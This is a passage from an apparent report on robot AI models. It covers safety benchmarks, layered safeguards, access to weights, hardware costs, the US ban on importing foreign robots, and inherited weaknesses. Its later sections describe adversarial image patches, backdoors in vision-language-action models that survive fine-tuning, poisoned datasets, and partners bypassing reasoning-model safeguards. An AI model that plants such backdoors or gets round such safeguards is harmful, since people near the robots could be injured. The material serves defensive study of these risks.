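| Dexmate | On-Device 1 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

The tests seem to have been small. The SO-101 percentages fit 15 attempts, with one success at the start and eight at the end. If so, the new model's true success rate on this arm could plausibly be from 30% to 75%. The Dexmate percentages fit 45 attempts, which would put the new model's true rate on that robot between about 61% and 86%. The improvement over the older model is still clear on both robots.

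When a model can be adapted with only a few hours of recordings, more people can make use of a copy, so control over the weights matters more.

### Testing movements and testing judgment

Google DeepMind also ran safety tests of the on-device model on specific robots, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The testers tracked collisions, motion quality and how well the robot coped with unfamiliar situations. The card contains no results for any of these measures, so a partner can't learn from it how often the robots collided with things.

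Google has published much more about whether its models recognise danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions that draws partly on hospital injury reports. The paper also describes a way to generate written rules for robots from such data, and reports a top alignment rate of 84.3%.

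Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, followed with ASIMOV-2.0. They used AI to turn injury reports and safety limits into realistic images and videos. The questions cover common-sense facts, such as that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. The benchmark has three parts:

- ASIMOV-Injury tests whether a model can judge the risk and severity of an injury from text, images or video.
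- ASIMOV-Constraints gives a model the limits of a particular robot, such as its reach or permitted force, and measures how often the model breaks them.
- ASIMOV-Video tests whether a model notices a danger as it develops.

Google's example of the video problem shows a child near an electrical outlet. An earlier Gemini Robotics model identified electric shock as the risk and 3.5 seconds as the last moment to intervene.

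In 2025 the leading models did badly on the robot-specific limits. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, report that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all broke them at least 30% of the time when they also had to reason about physics and images. Newer models score much better on the tests that Google used for the July release, which Utomo copied from its chart:

| Test | ER 1.6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ER 2 |
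|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 95.9% | 91.4% | 97.9% |
| Human proximity (1 metre) | 51.1% | 77.1% | 83.4% | 93.0% |

Google's previous robotics model did worse on both tests than two general-purpose models from its competitors, so a company choosing a model for a robot shouldn't assume the specialised one is safer. ER 2 scored 93.0%, which still means seven wrong answers in 100, and the score doesn't separate missed people from false alarms.

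The newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a reasoning model while it directs a VLA. Hansen and Xu list four abilities: enforcing safety limits, monitoring the surroundings, judging whether a task is physically possible, and asking a person for clarification. For example, a model asked to lift a box beyond the arm's capacity should refuse before the arm moves. If two similar bottles are on the table, it should ask which one the person wants.

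Google put its ASIMOV-Agentic scores in a separate Safety Technical Report, and Utomo points out that the launch announcement leaves them out. The benchmark is free to download, according to gmagazine, so outsiders can run it on ER 2 through the API. They can't test the movement models in the same way. A good ASIMOV-Agentic score is also not evidence that a robot running On-Device 2 without a reasoning model is safe.

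### Who supplies each layer of safety

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The On-Device 2 card recommends three layers around the model. Here is what each might do if someone asks a robot to hand a mug of hot coffee to a small child:

| Layer | What it can do | Who has to provide it |
|---|---|---|
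| Reasoning model | Recognise the danger and refuse | The partner, by connecting ER 2 or another model |
| Low-level controller | Plan a path without collisions and limit the arm's force | The robot maker or integrator |
| Hardware safety mechanism | Stop the arm if someone enters its working area | The robot maker or integrator |

The layers don't all protect against the same dangers. If the reasoning model fails to recognise the child, the controller will not stop the robot from handing over the mug, because a gentle handover involves no collision and very little force. A sensor that stops the arm when anyone approaches would prevent it, but the partner would have to switch that sensor off for the robot to hand things to people.

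Several layers of protection work best against simple collisions. Suppose a reasoning model using a camera misses 7% of people who come close, and a separate laser scanner misses 0.1%. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same person in 7 of 100,000 cases (0.07 × 0.001). But a stack of boxes could hide someone from the camera and the scanner at once, which would raise the real figure.

ER 2 is also too slow to be the only protection. Hansen and Xu report that it stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. But Utomo notes that the version for live video accepts only one image per second. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second could cross the one-metre distance in Google's test in the time between two images. Google DeepMind described the same feature in its earlier models as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

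Google designed On-Device 2 for robots without an internet connection, but these robots can't use ER 2, the reasoning layer Google recommends, because it is available only through an API. The partner could install another model locally. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), which tests models on household hazards, includes several vision-language models that developers can run on their own hardware, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B. The partner would then have to run its own tests of the local model combined with On-Device 2.

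Hardware stops are harder to build for humanoids than for ordinary robot arms, because cutting the power to a standing humanoid can make it fall on somebody. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 working beside a conveyor, with a light curtain across the open side of its workspace. The safety controller sends the robot a stop message instead of cutting its power, so the stop depends on the robot receiving the message and carrying it out.

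Google DeepMind evaluated On-Device 2 mainly on two-armed tasks with a standing robot. The model card excludes the risks of moving bases and whole-body control, so it does not cover the safety of humanoids that move around. According to the card, the model has trouble with unfamiliar tasks and with robots that have many joints. A partner that mounts the arms on wheels has to do its own testing for tipping and collisions with people.

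Even a full set of good model scores would not show whether a robot is safe in a particular building. Eide and Holt point out that a benchmark leaves out faulty sensors, imprecise motors and problems that arise during long shifts. They propose approving one robot for one type of task at one site, so that approval for a warehouse would not carry over to a care home. Their company is promoting its own certification scheme, but their argument is sound without it.

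### The case for and against selective access

Selective access lets Google vet companies before giving them the model. A company with trained staff and a fenced test area is less likely to hurt someone with an unfinished model than a stranger who has just downloaded it. Google's partners include the established robot makers Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots. Selective access also means engineers can find faults, such as an arm that jerks when a camera lens is dirty, on a few dozen robots before families have thousands of them.

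Google can also withdraw a model that runs on Google's computers. It scheduled ER 1.6 to shut down on 31 August 2026. In Google's test, that model followed safety instructions less than half the time.

The same shutdown shows the risk of depending on one company. According to Utomo, ER 1.6 was released in April, so its users had about four months before they had to move to another model. ER 2 costs twice as much, and careful integrators would have to repeat their safety tests. Users of the movement models face a similar risk if Google changes its plans or starts competing with them.

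Outside checks are scarce too. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* notes that the release includes no independent test results or deployment counts. The findings in *Look Before You Jump In* don't cover Google's VLAs, because its five movement models are all versions of OpenVLA, π0 or π0.5. Partners can test Google's models, but they have a commercial interest in staying on good terms with Google.

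Limited access also excludes many small groups. Google demonstrated On-Device 2 on the SO-101, an arm that many hobbyists and students can afford, but most SO-101 owners can't get the model. They can already use free models such as π0.5 or Praxis-1, so giving them Google's model as well may add little risk. No one has published a comparison that would settle this.

Selective access makes the most sense while a new model is being tested and its faults are least known. The case for it weakens as partners gain experience and free models improve. In the meantime, Google could address much of the criticism by letting independent safety researchers test the movement models on Google's computers, as it once let the OpenVLA team test RT-2-X.

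### What a partner can do with a local copy

On-Device 2 runs on the robot, so Google can't monitor how partners use it the way a provider can monitor a hosted service such as ER 2 or the Pi API. A partner could put the model on a robot that Google has never tested, disconnect a reasoning model that refuses too many requests, or raise the controller's force limit to lift heavier boxes, even if the agreement forbids these things.

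Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*, which covers the first version, lists bypassing the safety features as a misuse risk. The card for the second version does not mention this risk, although that version adapts to new robots much more easily.

Google still has more influence over a partner than NVIDIA has over an anonymous downloader. It knows who the partner is, can sue it and can refuse it the next model. Google could also require the software to check in periodically, but a robot meant for places without a connection would need long gaps between checks. These measures would do little to stop an employee from copying the weights and giving them to someone outside the agreement.

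## Unitree and hobby arms: what it costs to build a capable robot, and the American import ban

Google tested its restricted On-Device 2 model on a hobby arm called the SO-101. Parts for a pair of these arms cost less than $400. A programmable humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree costs about as much as a car. Both robots can run free models, so hardware prices keep few companies out, but getting a robot to do something useful is still expensive. In July 2026 the US government began barring new models of foreign-made mobile robots from the American market.

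### Two arms on a table

The SO-101's design is open, so people can print the plastic parts and buy the motors from ordinary suppliers. The official guide, Hugging Face's *SO-101*, explains how to source and print the parts and assemble the arm. Builders usually make two arms. A person moves the "leader" by hand and the "follower" copies it, while cameras record the scene to produce demonstrations for fine-tuning. The leader can also copy the follower, according to CNX Software's *SO-ARM101 open-source dual robotic arm kit works with Hugging Face’s LeRobot* (2025). This lets a person take over smoothly when the robot makes a mistake and show it the correct movement.

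The motors are the main expense, and Robotics Center lists the most common type at about $14 each. RCDrone's *SO-ARM101 Robot Arm Servo Motor Kit Pro for LeRobot* includes the motors, circuit boards and cables for both arms for $312. For people without a 3D printer, RCDrone's *SO-ARM101 Low-Cost AI Arm 3D Printed Skeleton* supplies the plastic parts for $65, which brings the total to $377.

LeRobot, Hugging Face's free robotics software, records the demonstrations, trains a model on them and runs it on the arm. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) introduced a small model for this kind of robot, with 450 million weights, about an eighth as many as π0.5. It can be trained on one graphics card and run on a gaming card or even an ordinary processor.

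The team tested SmolVLA on an SO-101 that had to put a pink Lego brick into a transparent box. They fine-tuned the model on 50 demonstrations, ten for each of five starting positions of the brick. It scored 90% from those positions and 50% from new ones. The team gave half credit on tasks like this for picking up an object without placing it, so the rate of complete success may be lower than these scores.

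SmolVLA also outscored a fine-tuned version of π0, a much larger model, averaging 78% to π0's 62% on three tasks with the SO-100, the arm's predecessor. SmolVLA was better at stacking and sorting, but π0 was better at moving a cube into a box. The developers ran these tests themselves on very simple tasks, so the results don't show that SmolVLA could replace π0 for folding laundry.

Like robots that use cloud models, an arm running SmolVLA can carry out one chunk while the software computes the next. Each chunk lasts about 1.7 seconds, so even a slow laptop that needs half a second to compute one can keep up.

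In the tests on real arms, however, SmolVLA carried out each whole chunk of actions before it processed new images, a weakness it shares with MolmoAct 2. A small plastic arm is unlikely to injure anyone badly in 1.7 seconds, but that delay would matter much more on a larger robot.

### A humanoid with its own computer

Unitree launched the G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, at $16,000 in 2024, and the smaller R1 at about $5,900 in 2025. These prices can mislead a company that wants to run its own model, because owners cannot install other control software on the basic G1. The developer version allows this and includes an Nvidia Jetson computer, but resellers have asked roughly $40,000 or more for it. Small models, such as Multiverse's compressed π0.5, can run on computers like the Jetson.

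The table compares the cost of getting each robot to do one job. Only the price of the two arms comes from shop listings. The humanoid's price is a round figure based on resellers' asking prices, and the other figures are rough assumptions, with labour at $60 an hour and rented computing at $2 per chip-hour.

| Item | Two SO-101 arms | Unitree G1, developer version |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $377 | $40,000 |
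| Cameras and equipment for steering | $50 | $2,000 |
| Computing for fine-tuning | $100 (50 chip-hours) | $1,000 (500 chip-hours) |
| Recording demonstrations | $240 (4 hours) | $7,200 (120 hours) |
| Skilled labour | $1,560 (26 hours) | $60,000 (1,000 hours) |
| Total | $2,327 | $110,200 |

The 120 hours of recording is based on an assumed 20 hours of usable demonstrations, the top of Physical Intelligence's estimate for fine-tuning π0. Each usable hour takes two people three hours, with one steering the robot and the other standing by the stop button. The 1,000 hours of skilled labour is about six months of one engineer's time, spent connecting the model to the robot's balance software, fixing failures and testing. The total for the arms excludes the laptop, which most builders already own.

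Skilled labour is the largest cost in both builds. In the humanoid build, it would cost less than the robot only if the engineering took under about 670 hours. With the cheaper R1, labour would be an even larger share of the total. A hobbyist who doesn't count their own time could build the two arms for $527, which is why the arms have reached so many people who couldn't afford a $100,000 project.

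Computing is a small part of both totals only because someone else has already paid for the initial training. Shukor and colleagues used about 30,000 chip-hours for the whole SmolVLA project, which would cost $60,000 at the same price. Anyone who downloads the weights benefits from that work for free.

The more expensive robot can walk and balance with the maker's software, and it can reach places that a fixed arm can't, but it is not necessarily more reliable. In the Horizon and Ant Group tests, even fine-tuned models often failed on humanoids. Neither build is ready to work without supervision, and the G1 weighs about 35 kg, so it could injure someone if it fell.

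People can now also build a humanoid themselves. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) describes a two-legged robot made from 3D-printed and off-the-shelf parts that cost about $2,500. The release includes assembly instructions, the software that runs the robot and simulated environments for training it. Using this robot instead of the $40,000 one in the table would be much cheaper, but would probably take more hours of labour, since the builder also has to make and repair it.

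### Who has gained access

Download counts are a poor guide to how many robots run a model, though they are the easiest measure of use. The 400,000 downloads of MolmoAct 2, for example, don't mean that 400,000 robots were running it. One person may download a model repeatedly, automated systems fetch copies too, and many people download a model, look at it and never connect it to anything.

Shared recordings are better evidence, because someone needs a working robot to make them. SmolVLA's training data came from 481 datasets that people uploaded to Hugging Face, recorded in places from university laboratories to homes. The datasets contain 22,900 episodes, an average of 48 each, which is close to the 50 demonstrations the SmolVLA team recorded for each of its own simple tasks. Many of the datasets are therefore probably one person's attempt to teach an arm one job.

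At 30 images a second, the recordings would come to about 98 hours, roughly 1% of what Physical Intelligence used to train π0. Yet SmolVLA averaged 78% on the three SO-100 tasks when trained with them, compared with 52% without them. Hobbyists have therefore gained access to robot models and also helped to improve them.

The recordings needed a lot of cleaning first. Some instructions were vague or missing, and a camera called "laptop" could be above the arm, beside it or on its wrist. The team used a vision-language model to rewrite the instructions and sorted the cameras by hand. The finished model is designed for images from camera positions like those in its training data, so anyone who downloads it has to mount their cameras to match. They also have to calibrate the motors, record demonstrations and fine-tune the model before the arm does anything useful, and then find out where it fails.

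Researchers have continued to build on these small models. *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026), for example, modifies SmolVLA to handle several tasks more efficiently. Researchers can do this kind of work without Hugging Face's permission or an expensive robot.

Humanoids are much rarer. Companies shipped about 15,000 worldwide in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Unitree and AGIBOT, another Chinese company, each shipped more than 5,000, so together they supplied at least two-thirds of the total. American competitors Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most. Barclays puts China's share of humanoid deployments that year at around 85%.

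Shipment figures show that American laboratories and companies that want a cheap humanoid have depended heavily on Chinese suppliers. The figures count robots that dance at trade fairs as well as those that pack boxes, so they don't measure how many of these robots do useful work.

### What the FCC decided

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which names equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it.

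The FCC's notice, *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), explains that a group of government agencies convened by the White House assessed the risk, and that the law then required the commission to act on the group's determination. The agencies were mainly concerned that foreign governments could use the robots to spy on Americans or take control of the robots remotely, and that American industry could become dependent on foreign suppliers.

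News reports mostly described a ban on humanoids and robot dogs, but the definition is much broader. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out what makes a machine an advanced robotic device:

- It moves over the ground and operates at a distance from its human operator.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock.
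- It has a sensor and a data connection of at least 200 kilobits a second.
- It has software that controls it.

Bluetooth is enough to meet the connection test, and the FCC has confirmed that the ban covers robot vacuum cleaners, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*. The definition excludes aircraft, road vehicles, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. An SO-101 clamped to a table also falls outside it, because the arm doesn't travel over the ground. A foreign company that put the same arm on a 5 kg wheeled base would need an exemption to sell it in the United States.

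Even a robot built in the United States can count as "foreign-produced." A robot is domestic only if its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its component cost. The threshold rises to 75% for robots delivered from 2029. Suppose a company in Ohio builds a humanoid from $10,000 worth of parts, including $4,000 worth of Chinese motors, with the rest American. The robot is legally foreign because only 60% of its component cost is American. If Chinese parts made up only $3,000 of the $10,000, the American share would be 70%, and the robot would count as domestic only if delivered before 2029.

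Parts from allied countries don't count as American either. Agile Robots, a Munich company, would face the same restriction as Unitree if it built its planned humanoid in Germany. But a robot designed in China could avoid it if a factory in Ohio built the robot mainly from American parts.

### Existing robots and exemptions

The decision applies only to new models. According to the commission's fact sheet (FCC, 2026), shops can continue to import and sell models that are already authorised, and people can keep using the robots they own. The decision also does not affect federal government purchases, which is odd for a measure based on national security, although other rules may restrict them.

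Several Chinese companies had therefore protected part of their American business before the ban. Caixin's *美国以安全为由管控人形机器人进口 FCC已注册型号可继续销售* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists Unitree, AGIBOT, Leju and X Square among the companies with authorised models. X Square is the start-up that gives away the weights of Wall-OSS-0.5.

The decision could have made robots already on sale less safe. Under FCC rules, the maker of a listed device can't use the usual simplified procedure to modify it, and Sidley points out that this would have blocked even a security patch. The FCC suspended the rule on the same day, until at least 1 January 2029, for software updates that protect consumers, but not for hardware changes. If Unitree found that a faulty motor made one of its robots fall over, it could change the software for robots sold in America but might not be able to sell a version with a better motor.

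A company can apply to the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for an exemption called a Conditional Approval. It has to disclose its ownership and suppliers and present a plan for moving production to the United States, including how many people it will hire and how much factory space it will add. Applications are due by 1 January 2028. According to Compliance Gate's *FCC Bans on Imported Robots*, companies may also import small batches of unauthorised devices to develop and test products, as long as they don't market or sell them.

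The first approvals for robots came six weeks later. The FCC's *Conditional Approval and Exemption of Certain Routers and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) announced on 9 September that the department had exempted four models from Husqvarna, a Swedish company known for robot lawnmowers. The list of exempt robots then included no humanoids or robot dogs.

Unitree was about to sell shares on the Shanghai stock exchange when the FCC acted. Three days later, Unitree updated its prospectus to warn investors that its future models might not be able to enter the American market, but said its main existing products were still authorised (Ma, 2026, *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). The Pentagon had also recently put Unitree on a list of companies that it believes have ties to or help the Chinese military, a claim China's government has rejected.

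### Can an import ban limit the spread of robots?

The ban does little to stop the spread of the AI itself. The legal definition mentions model weights, whether they run on the robot or on a remote computer, but only the origin of the hardware determines whether a robot is covered. An American company can download Xiaomi-Robotics-1, fine-tune it and run it on an American robot without breaking the ban. In July the US government was considering restrictions on open Chinese AI models. These might deter large companies but would not remove the copies people already have.

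Parts can also still enter the country, because the listing covers complete robots and not the motors or batteries inside them. A student can build the LeRobot humanoid by ordering foreign motors and printing the rest at home. But a company that wanted to sell finished copies would need an authorisation and would have to meet the 65% test.

The ban is likely to have a larger effect on businesses that want to use many robots. Authorised models will gradually become outdated, and American buyers won't get their cheaper and better replacements. Suppose a company has to buy an American humanoid for $100,000 instead of a G1 for $40,000. The first robot's total in the earlier calculation would rise from $110,200 to $170,200, or by 54%. But most of the labour is a one-time cost. If each additional robot needed only $5,000 of further work, ten robots would cost about $515,000 with the G1 and $1,115,000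 with the American model, more than twice as much.

The import ban could slow large commercial use in the United States while doing little to stop a determined individual or small group. Someone who wanted to arm a robot, for example, could use a model already on sale. The ban has no direct effect outside the United States, and Omdia describes Europe as a key market for Chinese robot makers.

However, the agencies wanted to prevent foreign surveillance and dependence on foreign suppliers, and a ban on hardware makes more sense for those purposes than for limiting access to capable robots, which is not the ban's stated aim. If Chinese robots became common in American warehouses, a dispute between the two countries could leave their owners without spare parts or updates.

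### Security flaws in Unitree robots

The concern about remote control has some basis. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in the wireless set-up system of several Unitree humanoids and robot dogs, including the G1. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, which could then spread the attack to others nearby. The researchers said they had tried to work with Unitree before publishing, but that the company had stopped replying.

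Unitree responded publicly a few days later. It said that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out as updates.

Researchers at the security company Alias Robotics separately reported that a G1 sent information about its condition to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. Many connected products send data to their makers, so this doesn't prove that anyone used the robot for spying. But a company that puts a robot with cameras and microphones in its factory would reasonably want to know that the robot is sending data out.

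The agencies' evidence included a different case from 2026, in which a flaw exposed camera images and floor plans from thousands of household robots. That kind of mistake can happen in any country. Justin Stewart, who works on digital privacy and security at Consumer Reports, thinks the ban is unlikely to fix such vulnerabilities, partly because the application for an exemption focuses on ownership, suppliers and American production. A company could meet these requirements and still sell a robot that strangers can control.

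A security standard for all robots would address the problem more directly. It could require makers to give each robot its own encryption keys, accept reports from researchers and provide updates for a fixed number of years. Such a standard would not remove the risk that a government orders a company to misuse its access, which is the best argument for treating some suppliers differently. The FCC's rule also fits that risk poorly, because it treats a Swedish lawnmower and a Chinese humanoid the same until the Department of War decides otherwise.

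### Objections from China and the industry

China's government quickly accused the United States of protectionism, according to Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The objection has some force because the rule includes a question about how many square feet of factory space a company plans to build, which a measure aimed only at security would not need. The US government can answer that a domestic supply of robots is itself a security interest, but this argument could justify protecting almost any industry.

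Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, told the Associated Press that the ban takes away an important future market from Chinese companies and protects American developers from price competition. Li does not expect the ban to slow China's progress with humanoids much, because Chinese companies have a large manufacturing base at home and can export to other countries.

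The ban could also hurt American research. Chinese analysts argued this in Ma's article in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and they have an obvious interest in doing so. But Nvidia's plans give their argument some support. In June 2026 the company presented a humanoid design that uses a Unitree body and is meant for other developers to build on. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, warned that the ban could affect such collaborations.

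The ban will probably do little damage to research at first, since laboratories can still buy authorised robots and import small batches for testing. The damage could grow when Unitree's next models come out. A university that can't buy one would have to pay more for an American robot, keep using an old G1 or build its own, and its students would spend more time repairing hardware.

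## Faults that pass from a shared model to the robots built on it

The American import ban depends on where a robot is made, regardless of which model it runs. A humanoid built in Ohio and one imported before the ban could both run fine-tuned copies of π0.5, and a weakness in the original could appear in each. Builders may inherit poor handling of small changes, deliberate tampering and bugs in the accompanying code along with the weights. Fine-tuning removes some of these faults, leaves others and can add new ones.

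### Small changes that make a robot fail

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks on which OpenVLA scored 76.5%. High scores on LIBERO are easy to misread because the test scenes barely differ from the training scenes. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) examined one group of ten tasks. In six of them, the object to be picked up starts in the same place in all 50 test scenes. In the other four, its starting position varies by at most 1.9 cm.

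*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven features of the LIBERO tasks, one at a time, to make 10,030 altered versions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran six newer models on these versions. The table combines success rates from the two papers.

| Condition | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 76.5% | 94.2% | 96.5% | 97.9% |
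| Different camera view | 0.8% | 13.8% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| Different starting pose of the arm | 3.5% | 6.0% | 75.1% | 38.4% |
| Reworded instruction | 23.0% | 58.8% | 86.0% | 83.9% |
| Different lighting | 8.1% | 85.0% | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| Different background | 34.8% | 81.4% | 95.8% | 93.7% |
| Noisy images | 15.2% | 79.0% | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Objects moved or added | 28.5% | 68.9% | 86.5% | 74.9% |

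Newer models cope much better, but they differ widely in ways the original test doesn't measure. GR00T N1.7 scored slightly higher than π0.5 on that test, yet succeeded only about half as often when the arm started in a different pose. Camera changes are still a problem for the latest models. *ΔWAM* (October 2026), a world action model, scored 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, but only 60.9% when the camera view changed.

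Many of these failures seem to come from memorised positions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, and the arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" barely changed the movement. When they moved the objects in another group of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

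Ide and colleagues found that LIBERO-Plus itself wrongly adds technical text, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381", to about 85% of its instructions. Removing this text raised the success rate of SmolVLA, the small hobby-arm model, by 18 to 41 points. It changed the scores of π0 and π0.5 by at most 8.2 points, so their scores in the table are still a reasonable guide.

A default setting can matter as much as the weights. In the public configuration of π0.5 that Ide and colleagues tested, the model carries out 50 actions, which take 2.5 seconds in LIBERO, before it processes new images. With objects moved 4 to 12 cm from their usual places, the model succeeded in 40.2% of attempts. When the team reduced the 50 actions to ten, it succeeded in 89.5%.

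### How well simulation predicts real failures

Simulated tests are only a moderately good guide to which model will do best on a real robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five models, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on nine tabletop tasks, both on a real arm and in three simulation benchmarks, which did not include LIBERO. The benchmarks' average correlations with the real-robot rankings ranged from 0.40 to 0.70, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. Light fine-tuning on data from the best simulator raised its correlation to 0.875.

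Unfamiliar objects reduced the real arm's performance the most, followed by changes in layout. Visual changes such as blur and coloured light had little effect. This doesn't conflict with the poor results for moved cameras in LIBERO-Plus, because moving a camera is a different kind of change.

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested π0.5 and a world action model in 200 attempts on real robots. Both did well under normal conditions but much worse when a camera view was missing or another object stood where the target usually was. The drop with the misplaced object supports the idea that the models rely on familiar positions on real robots as well as in simulation.

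In household simulations, *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) ran a GR00T model through the same 80 situations with and without a turned camera. At the most damaging angle, 21 successes became failures and 6 failures became successes, so total successes fell from 59 to 44. Bumping a robot's camera while cleaning could have a similar effect.

### What fine-tuning repairs and what it breaks

Open weights let outsiders find these weaknesses and sometimes fix them. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved successor to OpenVLA, on more than 20,000 simulated recordings with varied scenes. Its score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5% overall and from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed camera views, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses. Recording that much variety with one real robot would take a builder far longer.

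Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less robust. Ide and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on three LIBERO tasks, using scripted demonstrations that all began with the object in its usual place. On one task, the standard score stayed at 100%, while success with the object elsewhere fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. On each task, all seven training methods they tried reduced success at the other positions.

An integrator who tested only the positions used in the demonstrations would have seen a perfect score and missed the damage. The choice of demonstrations probably matters a great deal. When the team used LIBERO's own human demonstrations of ten tasks, success at other positions fell by only 6.6 points on average.

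### Weaknesses that carry over to other models

Researchers have also designed image patterns that make a robot model fail when they appear in its camera view. A pattern developed with one model often works on models built from it. The pattern in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), developed with OpenVLA, almost completely disabled a version of OpenVLA-OFT. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) also found that weaknesses carry over from a base model to fine-tuned versions, although attacks were generally weaker than when the researchers had access to the fine-tuned version itself.

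Some weaknesses even carry over to unrelated models. In *VLA-Hijack* (2026), the best earlier method caused an average failure rate of 37.5% on models other than the one used to design the pattern, and the new method caused considerably more failures. A company therefore can't fully protect its robots by keeping its fine-tuned weights secret, especially if anyone can download the base model. These studies tested open models, so they don't show how well closed models such as π0.7 would resist the same attacks.

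### Tampered weights and unsafe code

A backdoor is a deliberate change to a model that leaves it working normally until a particular trigger appears, such as an object in the camera's view. Someone could add a backdoor to a model and offer that model for download. Fine-tuning on clean data was once a fairly good defence. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that three earlier kinds of backdoor scored only 8% to 32% on the paper's measure of attack success after users' ordinary fine-tuning.

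The team then built a backdoor meant to survive fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on clean data, it scored 95.3% in LIBERO and 79.8% on a real arm. In one group of simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 95.6% of the time without the trigger and 2.0% with it. The score mainly measures how far task success falls, so it doesn't show that an attacker could choose exactly how the arm moves. But a robot that drops what it is carrying can hurt someone even if the attacker can't control its exact movements.

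Normal tests would be unlikely to reveal the tampering, because without the trigger the altered model succeeded in 95.0% of attempts, compared with 96.4% for a clean model.

Tampered training data are also a danger. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how a poisoned dataset can put harmful behaviour into a model even when fine-tuning changes only a small share of its weights. A builder who adds strangers' recordings to a small dataset takes this risk.

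Defences against backdoors are at an early stage. *TMT* (2026) presents a method for detecting them while the robot runs and another for cleaning the model. After cleaning, models with three kinds of backdoor still succeeded in 91.8% to 94.6% of normal simulated attempts. These figures show that cleaning preserves ordinary performance, but they do not measure whether it removes the backdoor.

As a simpler precaution, developers can publish a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint so that users can confirm they have the original file. This protects against altered copies, but not against tampering before the model's release.

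The software that comes with a model can also have security flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a fault in GR00T's code that let attackers remotely run their own code without logging in. NVIDIA fixed it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33183* (2025) lists a later GR00T fault with a severity of 7.8 out of 10.

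LeRobot, the free software that many hobbyists use, had a more severe flaw, rated 9.3, according to The Hacker News (2026). NIST's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) explains that the software accepted data over unprotected connections without checking who sent it. Like the flaws in Unitree's set-up system, a flaw of this kind can endanger a robot even when its model works perfectly. These flaws are easier to repair than faults in the weights, because a software update usually doesn't require the builder to fine-tune the model again.

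### Whether refusals survive robot training

Many robot models output only movements, so unlike a chat model, they can't refuse a harmful request in words. The closest they can come is to leave the task undone. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested whether π0.5 would do this in a simulated kitchen by giving it ordinary tasks with harmful reasons, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick.

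Giving π0.5 a harmful reason for a task made almost no difference. It completed 97.1% of tasks with a harmless reason and 95.4% with a bluntly stated harmful one. OpenVLA-OFT completed none of its 560 attempts with a reason attached, but it failed even when the reason was harmless, so these failures were not refusals. It had learned fixed instructions and couldn't handle an extra sentence.

Karne and Balaji also checked whether the models still held information about harm internally. A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in the original backbones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, its score was 0.20 lower for π0.5 than for PaliGemma when requests only implied harm, and 0.03 lower when they stated it bluntly. The classifier may have relied partly on particular words, since one that only counted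 words also scored at least 0.97.

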